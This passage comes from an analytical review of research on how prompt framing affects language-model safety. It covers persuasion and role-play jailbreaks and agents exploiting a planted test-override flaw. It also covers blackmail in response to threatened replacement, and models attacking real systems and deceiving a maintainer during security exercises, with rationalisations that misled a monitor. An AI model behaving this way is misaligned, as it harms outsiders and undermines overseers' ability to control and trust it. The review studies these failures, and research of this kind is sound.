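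The fourth condition, in which the model first refuses an unrelated request, helps to explain the result. This refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points in Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 points in Haiku 4.5. But all nine models complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, although the difference was slight in some. Stepping down to a smaller request therefore increased compliance in every model, and the models differed mainly in how they reacted to having just refused.

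The technique and the requests differed from those in the Wharton study, so this is not a replication, but it does make the Wharton result harder to generalise. Haiku 4.5 had become more compliant under all seven of Cialdini's principles but became less compliant under this technique. The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. This bears on the weak control for commitment, because it shows that an earlier exchange doesn't automatically make a model more willing. Both studies tested the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini. The commitment prompts raised its rate of not refusing from 32.7% to 65.8%, whereas Jordan's harmless question cut its compliance from 46.0% to 11.5%. The effect of commitment therefore probably depended on the earlier request being similar to the later one.

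Jordan also tried the technique on requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public safety tests. It did not significantly increase compliance in any model, and compliance in Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, rather than an opinion. When Jordan replaced 265 of them with requests for an explanation of the same topic, models answered 263 on all four attempts. The kind of output requested can evidently matter much more than how the user leads up to the request.

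### A character to play or a reason to comply

According to Zeng and colleagues, a role-play prompt treats the model as something that follows instructions, whereas a persuasive prompt treats it as something that responds to reasons. The two kinds of attack point to somewhat different explanations among the five for the gym model's false deadline.

A role gives the model a character to portray faithfully. If that character would comply, complying is part of the task, so instruction following and task reinterpretation both explain the result well. DAN is the extreme case, and Shah and colleagues' personas are similar because the attacking model chose them for their willingness to comply. To count either attack as evidence of objective shaping, researchers would need to check whether the persona also changed choices that nobody had asked about.

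Persuasion is harder to explain as simple obedience. In the Wharton authority prompts, for example, both versions made the same request and differed only in the standing of the person behind it. The persuasive version included no instruction to trust experts. It is more plausible that the prompt changed what the model believed, since a model might infer that an expert has a legitimate reason to ask. Social proof could work the same way, by suggesting that the request is ordinary.

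That explanation fits scarcity less well, because a deadline doesn't make a drug recipe safer. The model may instead have learned that urgent requests usually get an answer, which would raise the reference term in the log-odds formula. Meincke and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for all seven principles, in which models learn from human text how people respond to social cues, and human feedback then rewards replies that seem polite and cooperative.

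Commitment may work much like a role. Once a model has answered a request, the text shows a conversation in which it answers such requests. In Jordan's similar explanation of the door-in-the-face results, a refusal also commits the model to a position, and a smaller request succeeds if the model can grant it without contradicting that refusal. In both cases, the model's earlier reply acts like a character description, making some continuations more consistent than others. This may also be why the technique made Opus 5 more likely to comply with requests for opinions but not with requests from public safety tests, which mostly asked for usable content. A smaller version of those requests still asked for the kind of thing the model had refused.

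Mismatched generalisation could contribute to either kind of attack. GPT-3.5 refused all of Zeng and colleagues' plain requests but often answered the same requests when they came with an argument. This could have happened because its safety training had mostly covered plain requests, or because the arguments persuaded it to help. The researchers could have tested these explanations by adding the same arguments to harmless requests that the model sometimes refuses. If compliance rose just as much there, a gap in safety training would be a poor explanation.

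Real attacks often combine a role with a reason. Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill gave models a high-status or low-status role in simulated conversations. Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models in lower-status roles were more likely to follow harmful requests. According to 24tv.ua's *Синдром подчиненного*, the danger was greatest when the user claimed authority, for instance as a doctor or judge, and larger models were better at correcting for it.

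A subordinate role doesn't specify a harmful act, so this case is closer to the salesperson who leaves out the battery life than to DAN. But deferring to a superior is a large part of being a subordinate, and a model could reasonably take the role as an instruction to defer. The role also matters in practice, because companies deploy models as assistants and junior analysts without meaning to weaken anything.

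In several of the Wharton study's published examples, the persuasive prompt and its control gave the model the same role. The shared role can't explain the difference in compliance between them, but it may have raised compliance in both. It could also have changed how well the persuasion worked, since a model playing someone junior has more reason to defer to an expert than a model playing an expert.

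### Ordinary personalities

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary character traits affect safety even when nobody designs the role to do so. They used the Big Five, the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. They told five models, including GPT-4.1 and several Llama models, to answer as someone with a high, medium or low level of a trait. The models then took multiple-choice tests, which included general knowledge, moral judgement and resistance to common misconceptions.

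Low conscientiousness had the worst effect, lowering safety test scores by 20 to 40 percentage points in the three models the researchers discuss in detail. High conscientiousness raised scores on a test of moral duties by 6.9 points in Llama 3 70B and 3.5 in GPT-4.1, but slightly lowered them in Llama 4. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3 70B's score for everyday moral judgement by 10.5 points and had much less effect on GPT-4.1. The same trait can therefore make one model look less safe while barely affecting another.

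Literal instruction following explains a lot of this. The low-conscientiousness prompt told the model to respond like someone careless, negligent and irresponsible, and a careless person gets questions wrong. Scores for general knowledge fell as well. When a user challenged their answers, models with low conscientiousness changed them 76% of the time, compared with 29% for those with high conscientiousness. But the prompt had also described the person as unsure, so models that gave way were playing the role as described.

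The study also counts lower scores on a test of hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety. But that test measures how much a model knows about subjects such as biological weapons, so a model that gets the questions wrong is, if anything, less useful to an attacker.

Two other results are harder to attribute to carelessness. A combination of low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism reduced scores for everyday moral judgement by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, but general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. The models could evidently still answer well. They may have ranked outcomes differently, or they may have accurately portrayed an unpleasant person.

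High extraversion lowered scores on the misconceptions test by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, even though being outgoing has no obvious connection with accuracy. It had little effect on general knowledge. Fitz and colleagues point to research linking extraversion in people with managing impressions and a greater willingness to deceive. However, a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model is misleading or just wrong.

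A prompt for medium agreeableness, which describes the model as neither agreeable nor disagreeable, raised Llama 4's score on the same test by 9.2 points, a larger change than the extraverted prompt produced. Fitz and colleagues explain that a medium prompt is not neutral, because models already have a personality and the prompt moves them away from it. That may be right, but it also means that a change from the default doesn't by itself show that a particular trait was responsible.

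### What attack success rates leave out

Researchers usually have a language model grade the answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. But studies define success differently. Wei and colleagues accepted any on-topic answer, Meincke and colleagues counted partial answers, and Zeng and colleagues accepted only answers with the highest harmfulness score. An attack that scores 50% in one study may therefore be more dangerous than one that scores 90% in another.

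Graders also make mistakes. In the Wharton study, human raters checked 70 of the conversations, and their scores correlated with the grader's at about 0.73. That is good enough to detect a difference of 16 points over thousands of conversations, but checking the grader matters more when compliance is rare. If a grader mistakes 1 in 100 refusals for compliance, a model that never complies will appear to do so 1% of the time, more than four times the baseline Shah and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Jordan reduced this problem by using two graders from companies other than the tested model's developer and counting an answer as compliance only if both agreed.

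A jailbreak may succeed and still produce little harmful information. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) tested Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion on six open-weight models with 520 harmful requests. They reported the usual success rate together with a score from 0 to 1 for how much harmful information an answer contained. For Llama 3, persuasion raised the success rate from 20.0% to 45.8%, but the average information score rose only from 0.019 to 0.079, so most of the answers it obtained contained little harmful information. Role-play probably widens this gap, since a model can sound villainous without giving any information that would help someone cause harm.

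The same study shows how selection can inflate a result. It counted a persuasive attack as successful if any one of seven rewritten requests worked, but it tried the plain request only once. If each attempt had independently succeeded at Llama 3's plain rate of 20.0%, seven attempts would have produced at least one success 79% of the time, well above the 45.8% that persuasion achieved. Repeating the plain request would have gained less than this, because a model will refuse some requests every time, so attempts at the same request are not independent. But the published comparison still can't show that persuasion helped Llama 3 at all.

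The evidence is much stronger for Microsoft's Phi-4. The attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 29.4%, while seven independent attempts at the 0.8% rate would have reached only about 5%.

Zeng and colleagues' figures involve much more selection, because ten trials of 40 techniques allow 400 prompts per request. If each prompt independently had a 0.6% chance of working, about 91% of requests would succeed at least once. Many of their prompts were far more effective than that, as the first experiment showed. Still, like Wei and colleagues' headline figure, the 92% measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds, not how likely one persuasive message is to work. Zeng and colleagues had also trained the model that wrote these prompts on 230 earlier successful prompts.

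When researchers try many prompts and report the winner's score on the same requests they used to choose it, some of its lead will be luck, which can also make the attack look better than it is. They can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of requests and measuring it on another, as Wei and colleagues did for their three strongest attacks.

Rankings of persuasion techniques vary especially widely between studies. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found that scarcity was the most effective principle overall and commitment was among the weakest for most models, but in the Wharton study commitment was the strongest. This is probably because the Wharton prompts created a real earlier exchange, whereas the prompts given to the open-weight models expressed commitment only through the wording of a single message. A claim that models are "vulnerable to commitment" should therefore specify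 what the researchers did.

The most important thing missing from these studies is often a control. A role prompt adds a character, but it also adds length, context and a change of subject, any of which might affect whether the model refuses, so comparing it with the bare request measures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the character, researchers would need to compare the role prompt with the same request in neutral text of equal length, and give both versions the same number of attempts. For a role-play attack, the neutral text could describe a person whose traits have no bearing on the request.

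This control could change the conclusion in either direction. Compliance varied by 38 points among the Wharton controls, which shows that ordinary context can have a larger effect than persuasion, so some of what researchers attribute to a role may come from the surrounding text. Jordan's harmless question, however, lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance to 0.7%. The door-in-the-face technique cut compliance by 23 points compared with the request alone, but it would have appeared to raise compliance slightly, from 0.7% to 1.7%, if Jordan had compared it with the harmless question.

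## When the frame changes an agent's task or situation

An agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, for example by reading files, running programs or sending messages. Researchers can give an agent an ordinary job in which a forbidden shortcut is available, then test whether changing the prompt makes the agent take it. Nobody asks for the shortcut, just as nobody requested the lie in the gym conversations, so a changed objective is easier to tell from obedience.

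### A puzzle instead of a programming job

*Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) gave models small programming jobs, such as writing a function that sorts a list. The model had to pass five tests and report its score. The program that ran the tests had a planted flaw that let a hidden override file make it report full marks whatever the code did. Every system prompt told the model to respect all rules and access policies. One other sentence varied, covering twelve ideas about what makes an agent cheat, including rewards, threats, flattering identities and assurances that nothing in the test would last.

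The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported about 10,000 trials on seven models with 37 sentences. A later version, with a new title, reports 4,968 valid trials and 36 sentences, but the main results barely changed. When the prompt described the job as a puzzle that might contain hidden clues, Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the flaw in 38% to 40% of trials in the first version and 39% in the later one. Without such a sentence, it did so in 0% to 2% of trials in the first version and in none of 150 in the later one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 never exploited the flaw with any of the sentences, in 1,850 trials in the first version or 2,250 in the later one.

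The table gives the April results for Sonnet 4, with 50 trials per sentence. A range means Mouzouni ran the condition more than once or grouped similar sentences. A capture-the-flag contest is a security game in which players search for a hidden piece of data called the flag.

| What the prompt told the model | Trials with exploitation |
|---|---|
| It is an ordinary software engineer | 0–2% |
| It is solving a puzzle that may contain hidden clues | 38–40% |
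| It is in a capture-the-flag contest | 32–34% |
| It is an engineer, and the project may contain hidden extras | 22% |
| It is an engineer who always checks for hidden files | 18% |
| It is an engineer, and others have found shortcuts | 10–16% |
| It is an engineer in a coding contest | 4% |
| It is an engineer of exceptional ability | 0–2% |
| It is an engineer who may earn a bonus or lose the job | 0% |

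Mouzouni explains the pattern as what we have called task reinterpretation. A bonus makes success more valuable without changing what counts as success. If Sonnet 4 had been weighing the rule against the reward, the bonus or the threat of dismissal should have made cheating more attractive, but neither had a detectable effect. The puzzle sentence offered no reward, but it made finding hidden things part of the job, so using the override file could look like solving the puzzle rather than breaking a rule.

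The failure of other sentences to raise the exploitation rate supports this explanation. Telling the model to begin by listing every file on the system, or to reason carefully about how the tests decided whether code had passed, produced no exploitation, even though both instructions should have made the flaw easier to find. Telling it that the environment was disposable, or wasn't a production system, left the rate at 2%, so the risk of consequences probably wasn't what had kept the model from exploiting the flaw.

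An invitation to look for something is also close to an instruction, and Mouzouni's results suggest that the invitation accounted for much of the exploitation. The coding contest was a game without an invitation to search, and the exploitation rate was 4%. The later version of the paper tested another game frame without one, and the model exploited the flaw in 5 of 100 trials. The prompt with the sentence about hidden extras kept the engineer role and mentioned no game, but the rate was 22%. Neither the system prompt nor the user prompt mentioned the override file, so a model that had just read about hidden clues could reasonably have taken the file for one of them.

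Mouzouni could have separated the two explanations by keeping the puzzle and adding that files affecting the tests were not part of it. The general rule about access policies was too vague to separate them. Under either explanation, the model's ranking of outcomes would stay much the same, so the experiment is evidence that a frame can lead a model to break a rule without giving it new or stronger goals.

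Mouzouni also ran earlier trials without the rule, all giving Sonnet 4 the same task. The model never cheated in 50 trials with an ordinary prompt or in 50 with only a character description added. It cheated in all 50 trials where the prompt combined the character with explicit permission to put results before rules. Mouzouni concluded that the character contributed nothing, but the results don't establish this because no trials tested the permission without the character. Chowdhury and colleagues found that part of a role-play prompt can have no effect alone but still matter when combined with other parts.

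### What the null results can't rule out

The bonus and the threat may still have had an effect too small to detect. No exploitation in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Mouzouni estimates that the experiment had only a 30% chance of detecting a true rate of 5%. If Sonnet 4 cheated once in 1,000 trials by default, a bonus that multiplied the odds by 20, as the role did in the earlier worked example, would raise the rate only to about 2%, or one trial in 50, which would look the same as the baseline.

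Mouzouni also tested a flaw that was easier to find, which was better suited to detecting effects of this size. Sonnet 4 exploited it in 12% of trials without special framing, 68% with the puzzle and 80% with the capture-the-flag contest. Multiplying the odds by 20 would raise 12% to about 73%, so even a much weaker incentive should have been visible. But Mouzouni tried only the puzzle, contest and hidden-file sentences on this flaw. The results therefore rule out an incentive that works as strongly as the puzzle on the original flaw, but they don't show that incentives have no effect.

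The scoring was also crude. A program counted a trial as exploitation if any of the model's actions contained a word such as "override" or "bypass". Mouzouni points out that this could miss a subtle exploit. It could also count a model that opened the hidden file out of curiosity and then wrote honest code, and an invitation to look around would tend to encourage that behaviour. Some of the puzzle's measured effect may therefore reflect more exploration rather than more cheating.

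Other models responded less strongly and in different ways. Under the capture-the-flag sentence, the cheating rate was 14% for o4-mini, 12% for GPT-5-mini and 8% for DeepSeek-V3, and only o4-mini's rate differed clearly from its baseline. The puzzle framing had no effect on o4-mini, which responded most to being cast as a security tester whose job was to find exploits (18%). GPT-5-mini never cheated under any sentence in the separate test of different flaws, so its rate in the main experiment may not be stable.

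The models are also several generations old. Averaged over the five most effective sentences, exploitation fell from 9.2% for o4-mini, released in April 2025, to 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. Mouzouni thinks better safety training may explain this, but the models differ in other ways too. GPT-4.1, which resisted everything, solved the programming tasks without ever looking outside its working folder, so it wouldn't have found the file however it understood the job.

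### Goals, threats and dispositions

Threats have had much larger effects in experiments that aim them at the model itself. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), sixteen models handled email for invented companies. The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's prompt, and whether the company was about to replace the model. The emails also gave the model a way to resist. In the best-known version, they revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair. Either the conflict or the threat alone led many of the models to act against the company, for example through blackmail, but they almost never did so when both were absent.

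The blackmail result is better evidence of a changed ranking than the puzzle is, because nothing in the prompt redefined the job to include blackmail, and the harmful act depended on the threat to the model or its goal. But the scenario also supplied one secret, one deadline and few other options, so a model that was only continuing a story might have predicted blackmail as the next event.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where its reasoning described the situation as real, compared with about 7% of those where it described the situation as a test. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was playing along with a plot. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the model's own descriptions determined the groups, and whatever made it suspect a test might also have made it more careful.

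Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, criticised Anthropic's study for relying on a small set of handwritten scenarios. They used language models to generate a larger set, without malicious instructions or broken tools, and tested 21 models on it. In one scenario, an agent summarises patient records for an overloaded hospital, and a nurse tells a doctor that the next summary is still on its way. The risky response is to send the records to an outside service to save time, which nobody has suggested.

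Such behaviour was common across the 21 models. The persona in the prompt and whether the prompt presented the situation as real both strongly influenced it, while settings that control how randomly a model picks its words made little difference. Chen and colleagues attribute the risky choices to the models' own values, but that is hard to establish. In the hospital case, an agent that uploads the records may rank speed above privacy, or it may not have realised that the outside service was unsafe. A persona could affect either the agent's priorities or its awareness of the risk.

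In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models in varied situations for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because a scenario built to leave a model few options measures something different from one that resembles ordinary work. But a blackmail rate from one invented company can't be used to estimate how models behave in general. Researchers have to vary the features of a scenario separately to find out which ones matter. In April 2026, UK AISI also published work on how environmental factors affect whether a model acts against its user's intentions.

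### Attacks on real systems during security exercises

In 2026, some models mistook a real situation for a fictional one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents during capture-the-flag exercises. Claude models received prompts containing an invented scenario, a machine to break into, a flag to retrieve, and a statement that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The safeguards that normally block hacking were turned off, as is usual in these tests, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

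Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident by publishing a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a neighbouring system after its assigned target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise after accidentally making it impossible. A fault kept the model from ending the task, and it then entered a stranger's system.

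When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. On that account, the scenario frame had given the models a false belief without changing their objectives. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

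The revised account is based largely on replays. The researchers went back to a point in the record of an incident, edited or added to what the model had seen, and let the model continue many times. As in the *ANIMASK* replays, the model's earlier actions stayed in the text and could still influence the result.

### Evidence that the target is real

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed a fresh copy of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the surrounding history, and the copy judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% of them that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

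The model's answers also changed during the task. When researchers paused the record shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it answered that they might in up to 88% of cases. That figure fell to nearly zero by the time it published the package, then rose to roughly 30% to 40% after a program replaced the long history with a summary. New evidence probably doesn't explain the drop, since most of what the model saw suggested that its actions could affect real systems.

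The researchers then added stronger evidence at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. With signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Signs of a simulation didn't change its conduct either.

With one addition, Mythos 5 never continued with the original plan. The added line, which appeared in the results, stated outright that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation. In 22% of replays with this line, the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. This could mean that the model stops only when it is certain that a target is real. It may also have read the line as a statement of what the exercise included and obeyed it like an instruction.

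The model stopped 90% of the time when it was explicitly reminded which systems were in scope immediately before its next step. It stopped only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and it never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The effect is much like the pressure to stay in character, except that it comes from the model's own earlier steps toward publishing the package.

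The internal research model took the question more seriously. It spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company. But in replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Replacing the company's name with an invented one, or otherwise making the details look fake, reduced that rate to zero. Inserting a statement into its reasoning that the target was real raised the rate to 100%, compared with 14% for a neutral insertion. The model's behaviour therefore depended on what it believed was real, but it stopped reliably only when it had reached a firm conclusion.

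Newer models did better in most of these replays. In the replay from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Claude Opus 5 every time. But in the replay of the internal model's record, Opus 5 almost never declined. Its caution differed greatly between the two situations, which is another reason to specify the context when describing a model's effective objective.

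### Evidence that permission is missing

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real business 89% of the time when researchers interrupted the attack to ask. It also claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time, apparently because it could reach the company's site from the exercise and the names matched. The table shows how often it went on to act on the site after different edits.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Did more, such as scanning or changing data |
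|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The record of the company's age added nothing that Opus 4.7 hadn't already accepted, and it made almost no difference. The prohibition notice cut activity by two-thirds. This looks like the changed-belief explanation from the earlier list. The frame seems to have led the model to believe it had permission, and once that belief was in doubt, it mostly left the company alone.

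The note in the user's turn is weaker evidence for this because it was also an instruction, like Diep's honesty sentence. The notice is more informative because it came from the company's system rather than from the person who set the task, but a notice forbidding access is still hard to separate completely from an instruction to stay out.

The mistake was still careless, because Opus 4.7 had the knowledge to reach the right conclusion but hardly ever used it until someone asked. In replays without the added clues, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none.

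### The institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July 2026, this time with a deliberate internet connection. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

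In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the prompt had led the model to think the exercise had no solution within its scope. UK AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also went beyond the scope in runs that had the necessary instructions.

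UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) introduced a replay of the attack, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replay in full. Models on long tasks periodically receive a summary in place of their earlier history. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue while another program imitated responses from the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

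With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 statements, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays and attacked in the other three.

This result is less encouraging than Anthropic's, where a single unambiguous line stopped the original plan every time. The two teams studied different attacks, but the position of the evidence may also matter. Anthropic's line was right next to the decision, while the institute's statements were part of a long summary, after which the model had up to 50 turns to act. Anthropic's reminder lost more than half of its effect within three turns, so facts in a summary may lose their effect too.

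Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven tested, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The apparent size of the inconsistency depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

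However, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time in Anthropic's separate replay of this incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven that did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. Believing that a situation is artificial can therefore make a model behave better or worse. A model that thinks the test is about its own conduct tends to behave well, as Claude Opus 4 did on the blackmail test, but one that thinks the other people are just part of an exercise may see no reason to spare them. A model could interpret the prompt "this is a simulation" either way.

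### Belief or objective

A simple mistake about what was real doesn't explain how Mythos 5 behaved in either set of replays. If a false belief had caused its attacks, correcting that belief should have stopped them. In Anthropic's replays, the model's statements about the target changed a great deal, but its conduct didn't change until the evidence left no room for doubt. In the institute's replays, it attacked even where it would have said that the attack was wrong.

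An effective objective that ranks finding the flag above probable harm to outsiders explains them better. It also predicts that the model would look for a simulated route once the real one was closed, as it did in 22% of Anthropic's replays. But it predicts an attack even when the institute told the model not to attack, and in that case the model usually stopped. A better description is that Mythos 5 gave outsiders' interests little weight unless something in the text plainly ruled out the attack.

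The model may also have formed its beliefs because it was pursuing the flag. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human maintainer who uses such assistants would have the same file. If the models had been honestly confused, they should sometimes have made bad arguments that the maintainer was real, but the researchers saw none.

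When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing if it admitted some chance of real harm, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It admitted possible harm about twice as often when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% versus 13%). Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unexpressed doubts. In 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, one tool's output described the environment as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the finding as inconclusive.

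This kind of reasoning undermines the test for a changed belief, which assumes that a model forms a view of its situation and then acts on it. If the gym's retention model decides that it must be in a training exercise because that would make the false deadline acceptable, its objective is influencing what it believes about the frame. Correcting that belief won't help for long, since the model can find another way to justify the deadline.

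The same reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's claim that everything was simulated evidently made the monitor less likely to flag the actions.

Part of the habit may come from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model acting recklessly or dishonestly on an imitation website or application and excusing this on the grounds that the site wasn't real. The scenario frame in the exercises may then have let the model reuse an excuse it had already learned.

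None of this shows that the simulation frame changed what Mythos 5's choices favour. To show that, researchers would need to compare its conduct with its default policy, but the replays mostly added evidence to the frame instead of removing it. The exercises also told every model to break into a system, so each model had to decide which systems the assignment covered, not whether to attack. Mouzouni's sentences about a disposable environment came with no such assignment, which may be why they had no effect.

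However, the assigned attack cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic also built simulated tasks in ordinary software engineering, data work and system maintenance that a model could finish only by crossing the boundary of its workspace. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks had rewarded earlier models for getting around obstacles. If so, much of Mythos 5's persistence in the exercises came from its training, and the frame mainly affected where the model treated that persistence as allowed.

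In Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. This is consistent with the belief removing a restraint, but the belief was correct, and the model could equally have used it as an excuse after choosing to act.

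The best evidence that the objective was not to find the flag at any cost comes from the internal research model. The researchers reran its exercise with one change to the instructions, which now said the model could end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid reason, if a fault had made the task impossible. When they replayed the exercise from the point where the model's target had shut down, the model used the command within four turns every time.

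## Roles and training that keep a model safe

A single change to its instructions made Anthropic's research model end its exercise early. A role can also make a model safer, sometimes with only a word or two. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) told five models to act as a mother and a school principal, deliberately gave no description of either role, and then sent them harmful requests.

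### A mother and a school principal

In the full method, the model first answers in role. Critics in the same two roles then judge whether the answer is safe. If either objects, the model revises its answer, for up to two rounds. With DeepSeek-V3, this cut unsafe answers from 81.4% to 3.6% on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The table separates the effect of the role prompt from that of the critics. The last column shows results for a prompt that listed safety principles but named no role.

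| Model | No role | Role prompt | Role prompt and critics | Principles prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 59.0% | 3.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4% | 59.0% | 11.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.2% | 35.4% | 12.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 20.0% | 9.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 19.8% |

The role prompt accounts for 22 points of DeepSeek-V3's 78-point improvement. It cut the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of about 3, and the critics cut them by a further factor of 39.

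Zhou and colleagues argue that a role works better than a list of principles because it also specifies when each value applies. Their proof assumes that the role already produces the right values and the right reading of the situation. When used only as prompts, the roles did worse than the principles on three of the five models. The roles had an advantage as critics, since DeepSeek-V3 still gave unsafe answers 32% of the time when the principles served as both prompt and critic. Some of that advantage may come from requiring answers to satisfy two critics.

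The role prompt did more on another benchmark, SafeEdit, where it raised DeepSeek-V3's share of safe answers from 40.0% to 74.5%. Adding the critics raised it only slightly further, to 82.0%. But the researchers picked this pair of roles from 30 candidates because it did best on SafeEdit, so chance may have inflated the result.

The blackmail experiments used no critics, so the reductions came from the role prompt alone. Zhou and colleagues put GPT-4.1 in Anthropic's scenario about an executive's affair, and the principal role cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. In a version where the secret was a bribe, the two roles together cut it from 36% to 8%.

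These results are closer to objective shaping than the WildJailbreak ones, because nobody had asked for blackmail and the role didn't mention it. But as with the salesperson, the role could be shorthand for an instruction, here to behave properly. The role may also have made the model follow the plot less closely. Comparing the principal with a neutral role, such as a gardener, would help to rule that out, but the reported comparison is with no role.

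The main experiments measured only how models handled harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have looked perfect. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how someone might try to discredit legitimate dissent, and the model refuses, citing its values as a mother and a principal. Zhou and colleagues count this as a success, but a journalist or dissident could have good reason to ask.

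### Building a safe role into the weights

A role in a prompt protects a model only while the prompt is present and the model follows it. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to make a safe role permanent by training it into the model's parameters.

The researchers first had a large model, Qwen3-Max, invent a character who was honest, kind and competent at almost any task. Qwen3-Max then answered about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values as that character. Because a model might learn only how to fill in questionnaires, the researchers also turned the questions into everyday situations. For example, "I make friends easily" became a question about attending a community event in a new neighbourhood. They added 240 harmful requests, which the character refused for its own reasons.

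Finally, they trained smaller models on the questions and answers, leaving out the description of the character, so the models had to learn to answer like the character without being told to. According to the persona selection model, this should make them more like that character in general, by the same process that produces emergent misalignment when the character is bad.

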